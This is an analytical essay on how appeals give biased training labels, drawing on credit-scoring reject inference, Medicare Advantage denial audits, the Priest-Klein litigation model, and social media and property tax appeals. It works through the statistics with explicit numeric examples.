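Experts still disagree about whether reject inference helps. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, some argue that any benefit is purely due to chance, while others argue that it can bring moderate improvements. Kozodoi and colleagues' study is unusually informative because the lender had granted some loans without using its scorecard.

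The lender, Monedo, made small loans to customers in Spain. The data cover 39,579 applications that it accepted with a scorecard, 18,047 that it rejected, and 1,967 that it approved at random, including some it would usually have rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months. By that measure, 39% of the loans accepted with the scorecard were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

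Those two figures give a rough idea of how many good borrowers Monedo had been rejecting. It had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, then about 78% of the rejected applicants must have been bad risks for the overall rate to reach 66%, and the other 22% would have repaid.

The researchers trained scorecards with different corrections and tested them all on the random loans. The last column is the share of loans that would go bad if a lender accepted the 20–40% of applicants the scorecard ranked safest.

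| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all of them bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Extrapolation with a fixed cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Ordinary self-training | 0.806 | 23.9% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the older methods ranked applicants slightly better than a scorecard that ignored the rejected ones, but hardly reduced the share of bad loans. The researchers' method, bias-aware self-learning, did better on both measures. It first excludes rejected applicants who are very unlike the accepted ones, because a model's guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are so similar that they add little. A simple model then labels some of the rest, and a more powerful model learns from the result. The method deliberately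 leaves most rejected applicants unlabelled, and in simulations the best scorecards used guessed labels for only about 3–9% of them. Labelling everyone made the training data look representative, but the wrong guesses often cancelled out the benefit.

Kozodoi and colleagues found a larger problem in how lenders test scorecards. In a simulated market, testing only on accepted borrowers predicted that 1.4% of new loans would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. Their method also tests on rejected applicants. It randomly marks each one as repaying or defaulting, using the old scorecard's predicted risk as the probability of default, and averages the results over many draws. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

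This worked well for the overall figures, but it may miss a group like the seasonal workers. If the old scorecard wrongly puts their risk at 30%, the random draws will make 30% of them default, and the test will appear to confirm the mistake. The lender could reveal the mistake by giving loans to 20 seasonal workers chosen at random. It would expect 6 defaults but see about 2.

The researchers estimated profits by assuming an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, based on US statistics, and a lender that loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes. Better training added $2.97 in profit per loan. Better testing added $29.27, about 8% of the loan, by helping the lender choose how many applicants to accept. Nobody has observed these gains in a real lender's accounts.

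The same assumptions give a rough cost for the random loans. A borrower who repays returns $440 and one who defaults returns $220. With 66% defaulting, the average return on a $375 loan is about $295, a loss of $80 per loan, or about $158,000 across 1,967 loans. A lender that really earned $29.27 more per loan would recover this after about 5,400 loans, but at $2.97 it would need about 53,000. The corrections can be applied without random loans, but the random loans showed which corrections worked and that labelling every rejected applicant as bad would have been a serious mistake.

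The evidence still comes from one lender. The researchers had tested an earlier version of their method on the same 1,967 loans in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), so a fresh sample from another company would be a stronger test. The results may also change when a lender retrains repeatedly. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) found that models trained only on accepted borrowers become slightly less accurate over time. Bücker cites later work by the same researchers in which reject inference raised accuracy over repeated retraining, but recall, the share of target cases that a model finds, collapsed.

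### What a reconsidered application would add

When a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically, the European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive lets applicants ask for human intervention, give their point of view and request a review of the decision (Mondaq, *Consumer Credit Directive II*). Member states have had to apply the rules since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

If a lender reverses a rejection, it eventually learns whether the borrower repays. That is a better label than the one an AI company gets from a successful appeal against its system's block, which is only a reviewer's opinion that the request was harmless. But if the lender upholds the rejection, it still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid.

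A few successful appeals could give the lender its first repayment data on seasonal workers, but the people who appeal and win may be unusual. Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 people, of whom 200 would repay. If 20% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 ask for a review, the lender receives 40 requests from each group. If it then grants loans to 32 of the people who would repay and 8 of those who would not, it sees an 80% repayment rate, although only 20% of all the people it rejected would have repaid.

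A scorecard trained on those 40 loans as if they were typical would become much too lenient. The lender would at least find out, because the extra borrowers it accepted would start to default. A safety classifier that becomes too lenient after training on successful appeals may produce no such warning.

Reviewers may also override the scorecard based on information it doesn't include, such as a letter from a new employer. Kozodoi and colleagues list such manual overrides among the reasons repayment data can be missing not at random. In their simulations, a Heckman model beat their own method only when hidden information had changed the decision in more than 20% of applications. Banasik, Crook and Thomas also found that such a model may help when loan officers override the scoring rule, although any improvement was small.

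There is little published evidence on how borrowers behave after a lender reconsiders and accepts them. The closest figures come from *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023), a study of an online lending platform with 139,455 applicants. About 38% of them applied more than once. The platform approved 49% of their later applications, compared with 37% of all first applications. But applying again is different from appealing, and some of these people may have been returning borrowers whom the platform approved because they had repaid an earlier loan.

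Reviews under the EU directive could provide better evidence if lenders recorded which loans followed a review, what new information the reviewer saw and whether the borrower repaid.

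## Medicare Advantage denials compared with a random audit

Monedo had to make risky loans to find out whether applicants it would normally reject would repay. Checking a health insurer's denials is cheaper, because a doctor can read a denied patient's file and judge whether the insurer should have agreed to pay. US government auditors did this for a random sample of denials from June 2019. Insurers also reported how many denials people appealed that year and how many of the appeals succeeded, so the appeals record can be compared with a separate estimate of how many denials were wrong.

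The denials come from Medicare Advantage, the part of the federal Medicare programme in which private insurers cover older and disabled people for a fixed payment per patient. The insurers require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before providing many expensive services. The insurer's staff, sometimes using AI, check whether the treatment is medically necessary and meets the coverage rules. If they deny the request, the patient can go without the treatment, pay for it or appeal, and the doctor can appeal on the patient's behalf. The insurer decides the first appeal, and if it upholds the denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer.

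### Few appeals, mostly successful

The health policy organisation KFF compiles the insurers' figures. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials, and insurers overturned over 80% of those they appealed.

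In 2024, insurers reversed about 380,000 denials on appeal and upheld about 90,000. About 3.6 million other denials were never appealed. The 2019 audit suggests that most of these were not wrong, even though most of the appealed denials were reversed.

### How the auditors checked the denials

The auditors worked for the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG). According to their report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), they obtained a list of every denial issued from 1 to 7 June 2019 by 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of people in Medicare Advantage. They sorted the insurers into three groups by number of denials and drew a random sample from each. They sampled the insurers with the most denials more lightly, to avoid burdening them with document requests.

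| Insurers | Prior authorization denials that week | Denials sampled | Denials that each sampled case represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the most denials | 5,177 | 50 | 104 |
| Four in the middle | 4,761 | 80 | 60 |
| Nine with the fewest | 2,514 | 120 | 21 |

The nine smallest insurers supplied almost half the sample but only a fifth of the denials, so a simple average would have given them too much influence. The auditors corrected for this with the same kind of inverse weighting as in the policing example, which they could do because they had set each denial's chance of selection.

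Three of the 250 sampled cases were ineligible. Medical billing experts compared the other 247 case files with the coverage rules the insurer had cited. If a case depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records. If that physician thought the treatment was necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and had to agree. A billing expert then checked whether the request met the remaining rules.

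The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. That comes to 1,631 wrongful denials in one week. Insurers made many of these denials by applying criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain. In other cases, they demanded documents they did not need or already had.

Two cases show how similar errors can leave different records. One insurer refused an MRI to a 69-year-old who still had pain and weakness in one hand five months after a fall, because there had been no X-ray first. It reversed the denial on appeal. Another insurer refused an MRI to a 91-year-old with worsening back pain who had not completed six weeks of treatment. The physicians considered both scans necessary, but the second denial still stood three months later. Insurers had reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone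 appealed, so presumably nobody had appealed this one. An insurer that learned only from appeals would get a label for the first denial but not for the second.

The 13% figure also has weaknesses. The auditors depended on records that the insurers supplied. If the first physician considered a treatment unnecessary and saw no reason to consult anyone, the auditors counted the denial as correct without a panel, which made it harder to catch denials wrongly judged correct. But Medicare's guidance was vague about which extra criteria insurers could use, and the agency that runs the programme might have accepted some of the denials that the auditors counted as wrong. The audit also left out approvals, so it could not find scans that insurers approved for patients who didn't need them.

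### From the error rate to the overturn rate

The symbols from the first section show how a 13% error rate and an 80% overturn rate can both be right. The share of denials that are wrong is e, and a1 and a0 are the appeal rates among wrongly and rightly denied people. Out of all denials, a share e·a1 are wrong and appealed, and a share (1−e)·a0 are right and appealed. If reviewers reverse exactly the wrong ones, the overturn rate is

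r = e·a1 / (e·a1 + (1−e)·a0)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 denials, 5% are wrong (e), 10% of wrongly denied people appeal (a1), and 1% of rightly denied people appeal (a0). On average, 5 of the 50 wrongly denied people and 9.5 of the 950 rightly denied people appeal. If every appeal is decided correctly, the overturn rate is 5/14.5, or about 34%, nearly seven times the true error rate.

The same equation is easier to interpret in terms of odds:

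r/(1−r) = e/(1−e) × a1/a0

The appeal rates affect r only through their ratio. If an easier form doubled both rates in the example, to 20% and 2%, the overturn rate would still be 34%. More appeals therefore don't make the overturn rate a better estimate of the error rate, unless the extra appeals come from a different mix of people.

With an audit, the calculation can run backwards. Writing A for the overall appeal rate, the two hidden rates are

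a1 = A·r/e and a0 = A·(1−r)/(1−e)

In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials (A), and roughly 80% of those appeals succeeded (r). Every 1,000 denials therefore led to 75 appeals, of which about 60 succeeded and 15 failed. If 13% of denials were wrong, the 60 successes came from 130 wrongly denied people, and the 15 failures came from 870 rightly denied people. About 46% of wrongly denied people would then have appealed, compared with about 1.7% of rightly denied people, a ratio of about 27 to 1.

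The estimate of a1 is imprecise, ranging from 31% to 67% across the audit's confidence interval. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats KFF's successful appeals and the auditors' wrongful denials as the same error.

### Reversals that did not correct a wrongful denial

The audit allows a direct check on the formula's 46% appeal rate. By the time the auditors requested the files, about three months after the denials, insurers had reversed an estimated 343 of the 1,631 wrongful denials, or 21%. These reversals included every wrongful denial in the sample that had been appealed, plus a few reversed for other reasons. So at most about 21% of wrongly denied people had appealed by then, less than half the formula's rate.

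The overall numbers show the same gap. Successful appeals in 2019 amounted to about 6% of all denials. HHS-OIG reports a similar share for 2018, when insurers overturned 86,193 of 1.5 million denials on appeal. But the audit found that only 2.8% of denials were both wrong and later reversed. The confidence interval for that estimate is 1.4% to 5.7%, so chance could explain much of the gap, but there are also good reasons to expect a gap.

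A denial can be overturned because the original request was missing paperwork. A doctor may leave out a test result and include it in the appeal. The insurer was then right both to deny the request and to approve the appeal, but KFF's figures still count the denial as overturned.

KFF also counts partial reversals as successful appeals. In 2024, 27% of denials were partial, such as when an insurer approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. If the patient appeals and gets two more sessions, the appeal counts as a success, although the insurer and the patient were each partly right.

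The two sources also cover different denials. The audit drew on one week of denials at 15 large insurers, while KFF's figures cover the whole year and include smaller insurers. In 2024, the share of appealed denials that insurers overturned ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

Finally, an insurer may reverse a denial that it still believes was correct, because its quality rating suffers if it upholds the denial and the independent reviewer disagrees. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to grant them. In 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but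 Gaps Remain* (2026). Upheld denials do not automatically go to an outside reviewer in Medicaid managed care or the marketplace. These figures fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence about motives because the three programmes differ in other ways.

With the audit's lower figure, wrongly denied people are about 4 times as likely to appeal as rightly denied people, not 27 times. Out of 1,000 denials, about 133 are wrong, and insurers reverse 28 of these. If all 28 reversals followed appeals, the other 47 of the 75 appeals came from the 867 people whom the insurer rightly denied, an appeal rate of 5.4%. The auditors would then have found only 37% of the appealed denials wrong, although insurers overturned 80% of them. This estimate is rough, since it combines two populations and relies on a small number of reversals in the sample, but it shows that the result depends heavily on whether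 a reversal is taken to mean that the denial was wrong.

A model trained on these appeals as if they were typical would become too lenient, like the scorecard in the lending example. A company could also make the model too strict by treating every unappealed denial as correct. About 105 of the 133 wrongful denials would then enter the training data as correct decisions, and the model would learn to repeat them. This mistake is easy to make because a database may record "no appeal" and "correct denial" in the same way.

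### What the appeals alone can establish

Without an audit, an analyst can still work out the lowest and highest error rates that fit the appeals. In 2024, out of every 1,000 denials, 115 went to appeal and insurers overturned about 93 of them. If all 885 unappealed denials were right, e would be 9.3%. If all 885 were wrong, e would be 97.8%. In general,

A·r ≤ e ≤ A·r + (1−A)

The gap between the two limits is 1−A, the share of denials that nobody appealed. More years of the same kind of data would not narrow it.

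The table applies the formula to KFF's figures and to three kinds of care that patients may need after a hospital stay. The figures for the three kinds of care cover 19 insurers in June 2024. They come from two HHS-OIG reports, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and its companion, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, and from KFF's analysis of both.

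| Denied requests | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2019 | 7.5% | 80% | 6% | 99% |
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for long-term care hospitals, but the ranges overlap almost completely. HHS-OIG writes that the 95% figure "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". The figure is a good reason to examine those denials, but it doesn't show that most of them were wrong, because an error rate of 17% would fit the same data.

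The range also narrows if we assume that wrongly denied people appeal at least as often as rightly denied people, because the error rate then can't be higher than the overturn rate. This lowers the upper limit from 77% to 36% for long-term care hospitals, but only from 99% to 95% for nursing facilities. The assumption is plausible, but it could fail if the patients with the best cases are also too ill to appeal.

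All these limits treat the insurer's decision on appeal as correct. If insurers reversed some denials because they received new documents or wanted to avoid the independent reviewer, even the lower limit can be too high. The auditors narrowed the error rate to a range of about 10 percentage points with 247 files, while the roughly 470,000 appeals in 2024 leave a range of 89 points.

### Priest and Klein on the cases that reach court

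Legal scholars have a similar problem with court records, because many disputes end before a verdict. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) models which disputes go to trial. In the model, each case's true merit is a point on a line, and the plaintiff wins if the point lies beyond the legal standard. Each side estimates the point with some error, then works out the plaintiff's chance of winning.

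The two sides go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

Pp and Pd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, C is the combined cost of a trial, S is the combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. If $100,000 is at stake and a trial costs $30,000 more than a settlement, the estimates must differ by more than 30 percentage points.

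Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* gives two examples of which cases meet this condition. The two sides disagree about the facts by the same amount in both. In a close case, the plaintiff puts their chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they would go to trial over the $100,000. In a case that the plaintiff will almost certainly lose, the same disagreement produces estimates of about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

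Trials therefore consist mainly of close cases. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, only the closest cases remain in dispute, and about half fall on each side of the legal standard. Plaintiffs then win about 50% of trials, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. This holds whether most of the underlying disputes are strong or weak. If a new law made it easier for plaintiffs to win, the cases that became clear would settle, and courts would hear the cases that were close under the new law. Priest and Klein concluded that nothing about the legal standard or the settled disputes can be inferred from win rates at trial.

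Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that the 50% result follows from the model as the errors shrink towards zero. But real disputes are probably far from that limit. Priest and Klein inferred from a 1% trial rate that 99% of cases settle, but judges also decide many cases without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and argue that selection is therefore only partial and that win rates carry some information.

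Priest and Klein's more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, has held up much better. The best test, in Klerman and Lee's view, used a method like the HHS-OIG audit. Experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that had settled, and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Trials resolved 10% of the claims that involved an error and 23% of those that did not. An estimate based only on the tried cases would therefore have understated the share of claims that had merit. The insurance data are biased in the opposite direction, because people appeal wrongful denials more often than correct ones.

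Patients' success rates are also far from 50%. They won 81% of appeals in 2024, but only 36% of those over long-term care hospitals. A likely reason is that the first appeal has no settlement stage. When one side in a lawsuit is clearly going to win, the case settles and never enters the trial statistics. When an insurer recognises a clear mistake, it overturns the denial, which is counted as a win for the patient. The independent reviewer's decisions would be a fairer test of the model, because by then the insurer has had a chance to concede.

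The stakes are often unequal too. In Priest and Klein's model, the side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials, and an MRI that costs the insurer $365 may matter much more to the patient. In other models, the better-informed side wins more often, which could favour patients whose doctors know their condition well. The economist Steven Shavell showed that any win rate is possible in some of these models. An overturn rate close to 50% would therefore not be evidence that appeals are representative.

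### Audits since 2019

The 13% figure may no longer hold. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, which addresses one of the main causes the auditors found. HHS-OIG lists all three recommendations from its audit as implemented, the last in July 2025.

The appeals cannot show whether these changes worked. Successful appeals rose from about 6% of denials in 2019 to 9.3% in 2024. This could have happened because the error rate rose from 13% to 20% while wrongly denied people kept appealing 46% of the time, or because the error rate stayed at 13% while their appeal rate rose from 46% to 71%. Both explanations fit KFF's figures equally well, as do many in between.

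None of the newer reviews measures how often Medicare Advantage denials are wrong. HHS-OIG's two reports from June 2026 count denials and appeals but give no error rate based on case files. In November 2026 UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, published a review of its own medical policies. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review examined how the company writes its criteria, not how it applies them to patients' requests. The government's annual audits check samples of denials, but HHS-OIG noted in 2022 that they produce no overall error rate.

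The government began a pilot in 2026 to collect data on requests, denials and appeals for each service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. That data would allow a separate range for each service, but the ranges would stay wide wherever few people appeal. The large insurers' new public figures for 2025 are less useful because insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, and without that number even the worst-case limits can't be calculated.

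HHS-OIG has said it will examine a sample of case files on care after hospital stays. It has also announced *MAOs’ Use of Prior Authorization for Part B Drugs* (2026), a study of prior authorization for drugs that doctors administer, which was still in progress in autumn 2026. The announcement refers to documentation "in selected cases". Unless the auditors select those cases at random, the study may explain why some denials are wrong without showing how many are.

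## Who appeals a social media removal

Social media platforms handle far more appeals than health insurers do. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, suspend an account or make either harder to find. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million such decisions over two years through the platforms' own complaint systems. Platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, and could use these reversals as training labels. As with Medicare denials, all of these labels come from people who chose to appeal.

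### Why people appeal or stay silent

Research on property taxes offers a simple model of this choice. In the United States, local officials estimate the value of each home and tax the owner on that estimate. An owner who thinks it is too high can appeal. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, assume that an owner appeals if

chance of winning × tax saved by winning > cost of appealing

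An owner weighs their own estimates of the chance of success and the saving against the money, time and stress involved. An owner who doesn't know that appeals exist won't file one, however large the saving. The same applies to someone who has had a post or an account removed.

Even users who appeal may not understand the decision they are appealing. In a pilot of a new appeals form on the discussion site Reddit, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form wrote that they didn't know why moderators had banned them, although the ban message gave a reason (Atreja, Im and colleagues, *AppealMod*, 2023). Users may also not know where else they can appeal. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), platforms do too little to tell people in the EU about independent bodies like the Appeals Centre, which reviews moderation decisions for free.

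People are probably more likely to appeal when more is at stake. Losing an account can mean losing a business or years of photos. From April 2025 to March 2026, 44% of the disputes that the Appeals Centre could consider were about accounts and 16% were about users' own removed posts, even though it accepted account disputes for only part of that year. These figures are shares of disputes, and calculating appeal rates would require the number of suspensions and removals.

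Confidence also affects who appeals. In an experiment in Indianapolis, Holz and colleagues promised some homeowners a payment if they appealed and saved less than $75. Black and Hispanic owners were 14.4 percentage points more likely to appeal with this promise than with a step-by-step guide alone. Telling them how much the average appeal saves had no such effect. The researchers conclude that these owners expected the county to treat them worse than average, so only money that didn't depend on the county changed their minds.

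Appealing can also expose a person's identity. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a woman who sent identity documents while trying to recover accounts that hackers had seized and Meta had then deleted. Someone who posts under a false name to hide from an abusive partner might rather lose the account than send such documents. People who don't appeal for this reason leave no record of it, so they are hard to count.

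Language is another barrier, though organisations can help people overcome it. The Appeals Centre's forms come in seven languages, but not Slovak. Slovakia was still among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person, and the Slovak association digiQ submitted disputes about hate speech in Slovak.

### A form that most appellants abandoned

On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community and can ban users, who can appeal by sending a message. Atreja and colleagues built AppealMod to spare moderators from reading insincere and abusive appeals. A bot replies to each appeal with a link to a form and hides the appeal from moderators until the user completes the form. Users must explain what they did, which rule they broke and how they would behave in future. They also see five comments and choose which ones the community should allow. Half of those who completed the form did so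 within about five minutes of opening it.

The researchers tested this in r/pics, a picture-sharing community with over 29 million users, for four months in 2022. The bot randomly assigned 880 users who appealed to either the ordinary process or the form.

| | Ordinary process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
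| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Share granted, of those that moderators saw | 11% | 32% |

About 70% of users who got the form abandoned their appeals. Users completed the form for 33% of ordinary appeals but only 9% of appeals that software rated as toxic. Moderators therefore had far less to read but still granted about as many appeals as before.

With counts this small, the form may still have discouraged many people with a good case. The 95% confidence interval for its effect, calculated from the table, runs from 5.5 percentage points fewer successful appeals to 2.5 points more, compared with a success rate of only 11% without the form. There is some evidence that people with better cases were less likely to give up. Atreja and colleagues trained a model on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict, from the wording of the first message, whether moderators would grant an appeal. Users whose messages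 scored higher were more likely to finish the form.

The form changed the labels as well as the workload. Because the bot assigned users at random, the bans in the two groups should have been about equally justified, but the overturn rate was nearly three times as high with the form. A company that added such a form could take the higher overturn rate to mean that its bans had become much less accurate. The form also reduced the number of bans that moderators upheld on appeal from 390 to 89. A company would therefore lose most of the examples that show a model which disputed cases break the rules, which are useful in training.

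A granted appeal on r/pics doesn't necessarily mean that the ban was a mistake. Moderators looked for signs that users had reflected on their behaviour, and one said that a user's stated willingness to follow the guidelines was enough to lift a ban. A monitor trained to treat these reversals as false positives would learn to allow behaviour that the moderators still forbid.

The form was in English. Atreja and colleagues collected no demographic data, so they could not tell whether the form discouraged some groups of users more than others.

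### Differences between groups of users

Platforms remove posts from some groups more often than others. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 909 people in the United States about whether a platform had taken down their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender participants, 46% said yes, compared with 26% of cisgender participants. Among conservatives, 34% said yes, compared with 25% of political moderates. Black participants did not report significantly more content removals than white participants, but 16% of them had lost an account, compared with 10% of white participants.

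A second survey asked people from these three groups what content platforms had removed. Of 66 transgender participants, 14 described posts that a platform had removed as adult content even though the posts followed its rules, including one case involving pictures of cats. Only 2 of 70 conservatives described such removals, while 14 described posts that the researchers classed as clear misinformation.

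The researchers worked from users' descriptions of the removed posts, not the posts themselves. They also note that they are all politically liberal and that this affected their analysis. But if their classification is roughly right, it complicates TSPA's expectation that appeals come mostly from people who sincerely believe the platform was wrong. Someone who posts false medical claims may sincerely believe them, so sincerity alone won't make wrongly blocked people appeal more often than rightly blocked ones.

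Reports of harmful posts vary between groups too. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), people judged identical comments, and the predicted probability of asking for a comment's removal was 0.39 for Asian, 0.35 for Black and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. Asian participants did not find the comments more toxic than others did, so they seem to have had a lower threshold for removal. A classifier trained on reports would learn the threshold of whichever groups report most.

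*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes campaigns in which people report sex workers and LGBTQ+ creators to silence them. If reviewers wrongly confirm those reports, harmless posts enter the training data labelled as harmful.

### Property tax appeals by race

These surveys show who loses posts but not who appeals. Property tax data provide better measurements because a home's sale price shows whether the official estimate was too high, even if the owner never appealed. Larger counties usually produce these estimates with automated valuation models, so the appeals are often about a computer's mistakes.

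Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, compared officials' estimates of home values with sale prices across most of the United States. Relative to sale price, the average estimate was 9.8% higher for Black and Hispanic owners than for white owners who faced the same tax rates. Just over half of the gap lay between neighbourhoods, because officials' estimates respond too little to local conditions. To see whether appeals explained some of the rest, the researchers used records from 2002 to 2015 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, to compare homeowners in the same small neighbourhood and year.

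| Stage | County average | Difference for Black homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals in a given year | 14.6% | 1.1 percentage points lower |
| Wins, if they appeal | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Cut in the estimate, if they win | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

Each difference is small, but together they widen the gap by about 0.2% a year. Over the 14 years that the typical Cook County homeowner stays, that adds up to 2.8%, or roughly half of the gap within neighbourhoods. This rough calculation ignores how one appeal might affect the decision to file another. Black owners' homes were more overvalued than their neighbours' homes, and appeals corrected less of the overvaluation. A county that judged its valuations by successful appeals would underestimate its errors on Black owners' homes.

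Encouraging more people to appeal may not solve this. In the Indianapolis experiment, only 40% of Black and Hispanic owners had known they could appeal, compared with 64% of other owners. Information and help greatly increased appeals in both groups, but only the other owners won more reductions. Holz and colleagues attribute this to discrimination. In a separate test, they found that county assessors were less likely to answer Black and Hispanic owners who wrote for help with an appeal.

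Help from AI could also widen the gap. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, a website with evidence and instructions for an appeal. Half of them also got an AI chatbot, which raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, though the researchers call the evidence for a widening gap only suggestive.

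### Equal error rates, unequal appeals

Lower appeal rates in one group can make a model less accurate for that group than for another, even if it started out equally accurate for both.

Suppose a platform's classifier wrongly removes 200 harmless posts a month from English speakers and 200 from an equally active group of Slovak speakers. English speakers appeal 40% of these removals and Slovak speakers appeal 10%. Reviewers always decide correctly, and the platform retrains the classifier every month. For simplicity, assume that each successful appeal prevents one wrong removal in the same language in every later month.

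| Month | Wrong removals, English | Wrong removals, Slovak | Successful appeals, English | Successful appeals, Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 180 | 48 | 18 |
| 3 | 72 | 162 | 29 | 16 |
| 4 | 43 | 146 | 17 | 15 |

By month 4, the platform wrongly removes more than three times as many Slovak posts as English ones, but it gets almost the same number of successful appeals from each group and might conclude that it treats them equally. In month 1, the two groups had the same number of wrong removals, but English had more successful appeals, so a company that used those appeals to decide where to send its engineers would have sent them to the wrong language.

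The gap would grow more slowly if learning from English posts also improved decisions on Slovak ones. The table also leaves out harmful posts that the classifier wrongly allows.

### How reviewers get appeals wrong

The reviewers in that example never make mistakes, but real ones can repeat the original error. If the platform's guidance wrongly treats a reclaimed slur as hate speech, for example, a second reviewer who follows it will uphold the removal. A reviewer who can see the original decision may also defer to it, especially if they have little time to examine the case.

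Automated reviews can repeat the same mistake on a larger scale. TSPA notes that platforms often limit automation in appeals to tasks such as prioritizing cases and deciding low-impact ones, because appeals are meant to catch errors made elsewhere. Meta went further in March 2026, saying that AI would do more of the judging of accounts and handling of appeals. That month it flagged Camille Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Constantin reports that Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. If a company used rejections like this as labels, a wrongful ban would enter the training data as a confirmed correct one.

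Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says its older tools made the bans journalists asked about. The new AI may well be better on average, but the comparison depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. If Meta counted only the decisions its AI reversed on appeal, it would miss any error the AI repeated on appeal.

Reviewers can also reverse decisions that were correct, and appellants can learn how to persuade them. Atreja and colleagues' model predicted moderators' decisions fairly well from the words of the first message alone, which suggests that appeals with certain wording succeed more often. People can share wording that works, and a chatbot can write it. AppealMod's test used the same five comments for everyone, so banned users could also share the answers.

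This can quickly make the labels less accurate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 40 of the wrong removals and 90 of the right ones, and reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong removals they see and 10% of the right ones. That produces 45 reversals, of which 9, or 20%, are for posts that broke the rules. Then users learn that reviewers accept the excuse "it was satire", and reviewers start to reverse 30% of the right removals they see. That produces 63 reversals, of which 27, or 43%, are for posts that broke the rules. A classifier trained on these reversals would start to allow such posts.

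Repeated appeals have a similar effect. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of wrongly succeeding, someone who can try three times has a 27% chance of wrongly succeeding at least once.

### Disputes that reach an independent reviewer

An outside body can catch some of the errors that a platform's own reviewers repeat. The Appeals Centre judges whether a decision followed the platform's policies, taking human rights into account. Its figures for April 2025 to March 2026 cover cases where it could examine the content.

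| Decision in dispute | Cases examined | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 52% is well above the 30% of decisions that platforms reversed on internal appeal, but the gap doesn't prove that their reviewers are too deferential. People who go to an outside body may have unusually strong cases, and the two figures cover different mixes of decisions.

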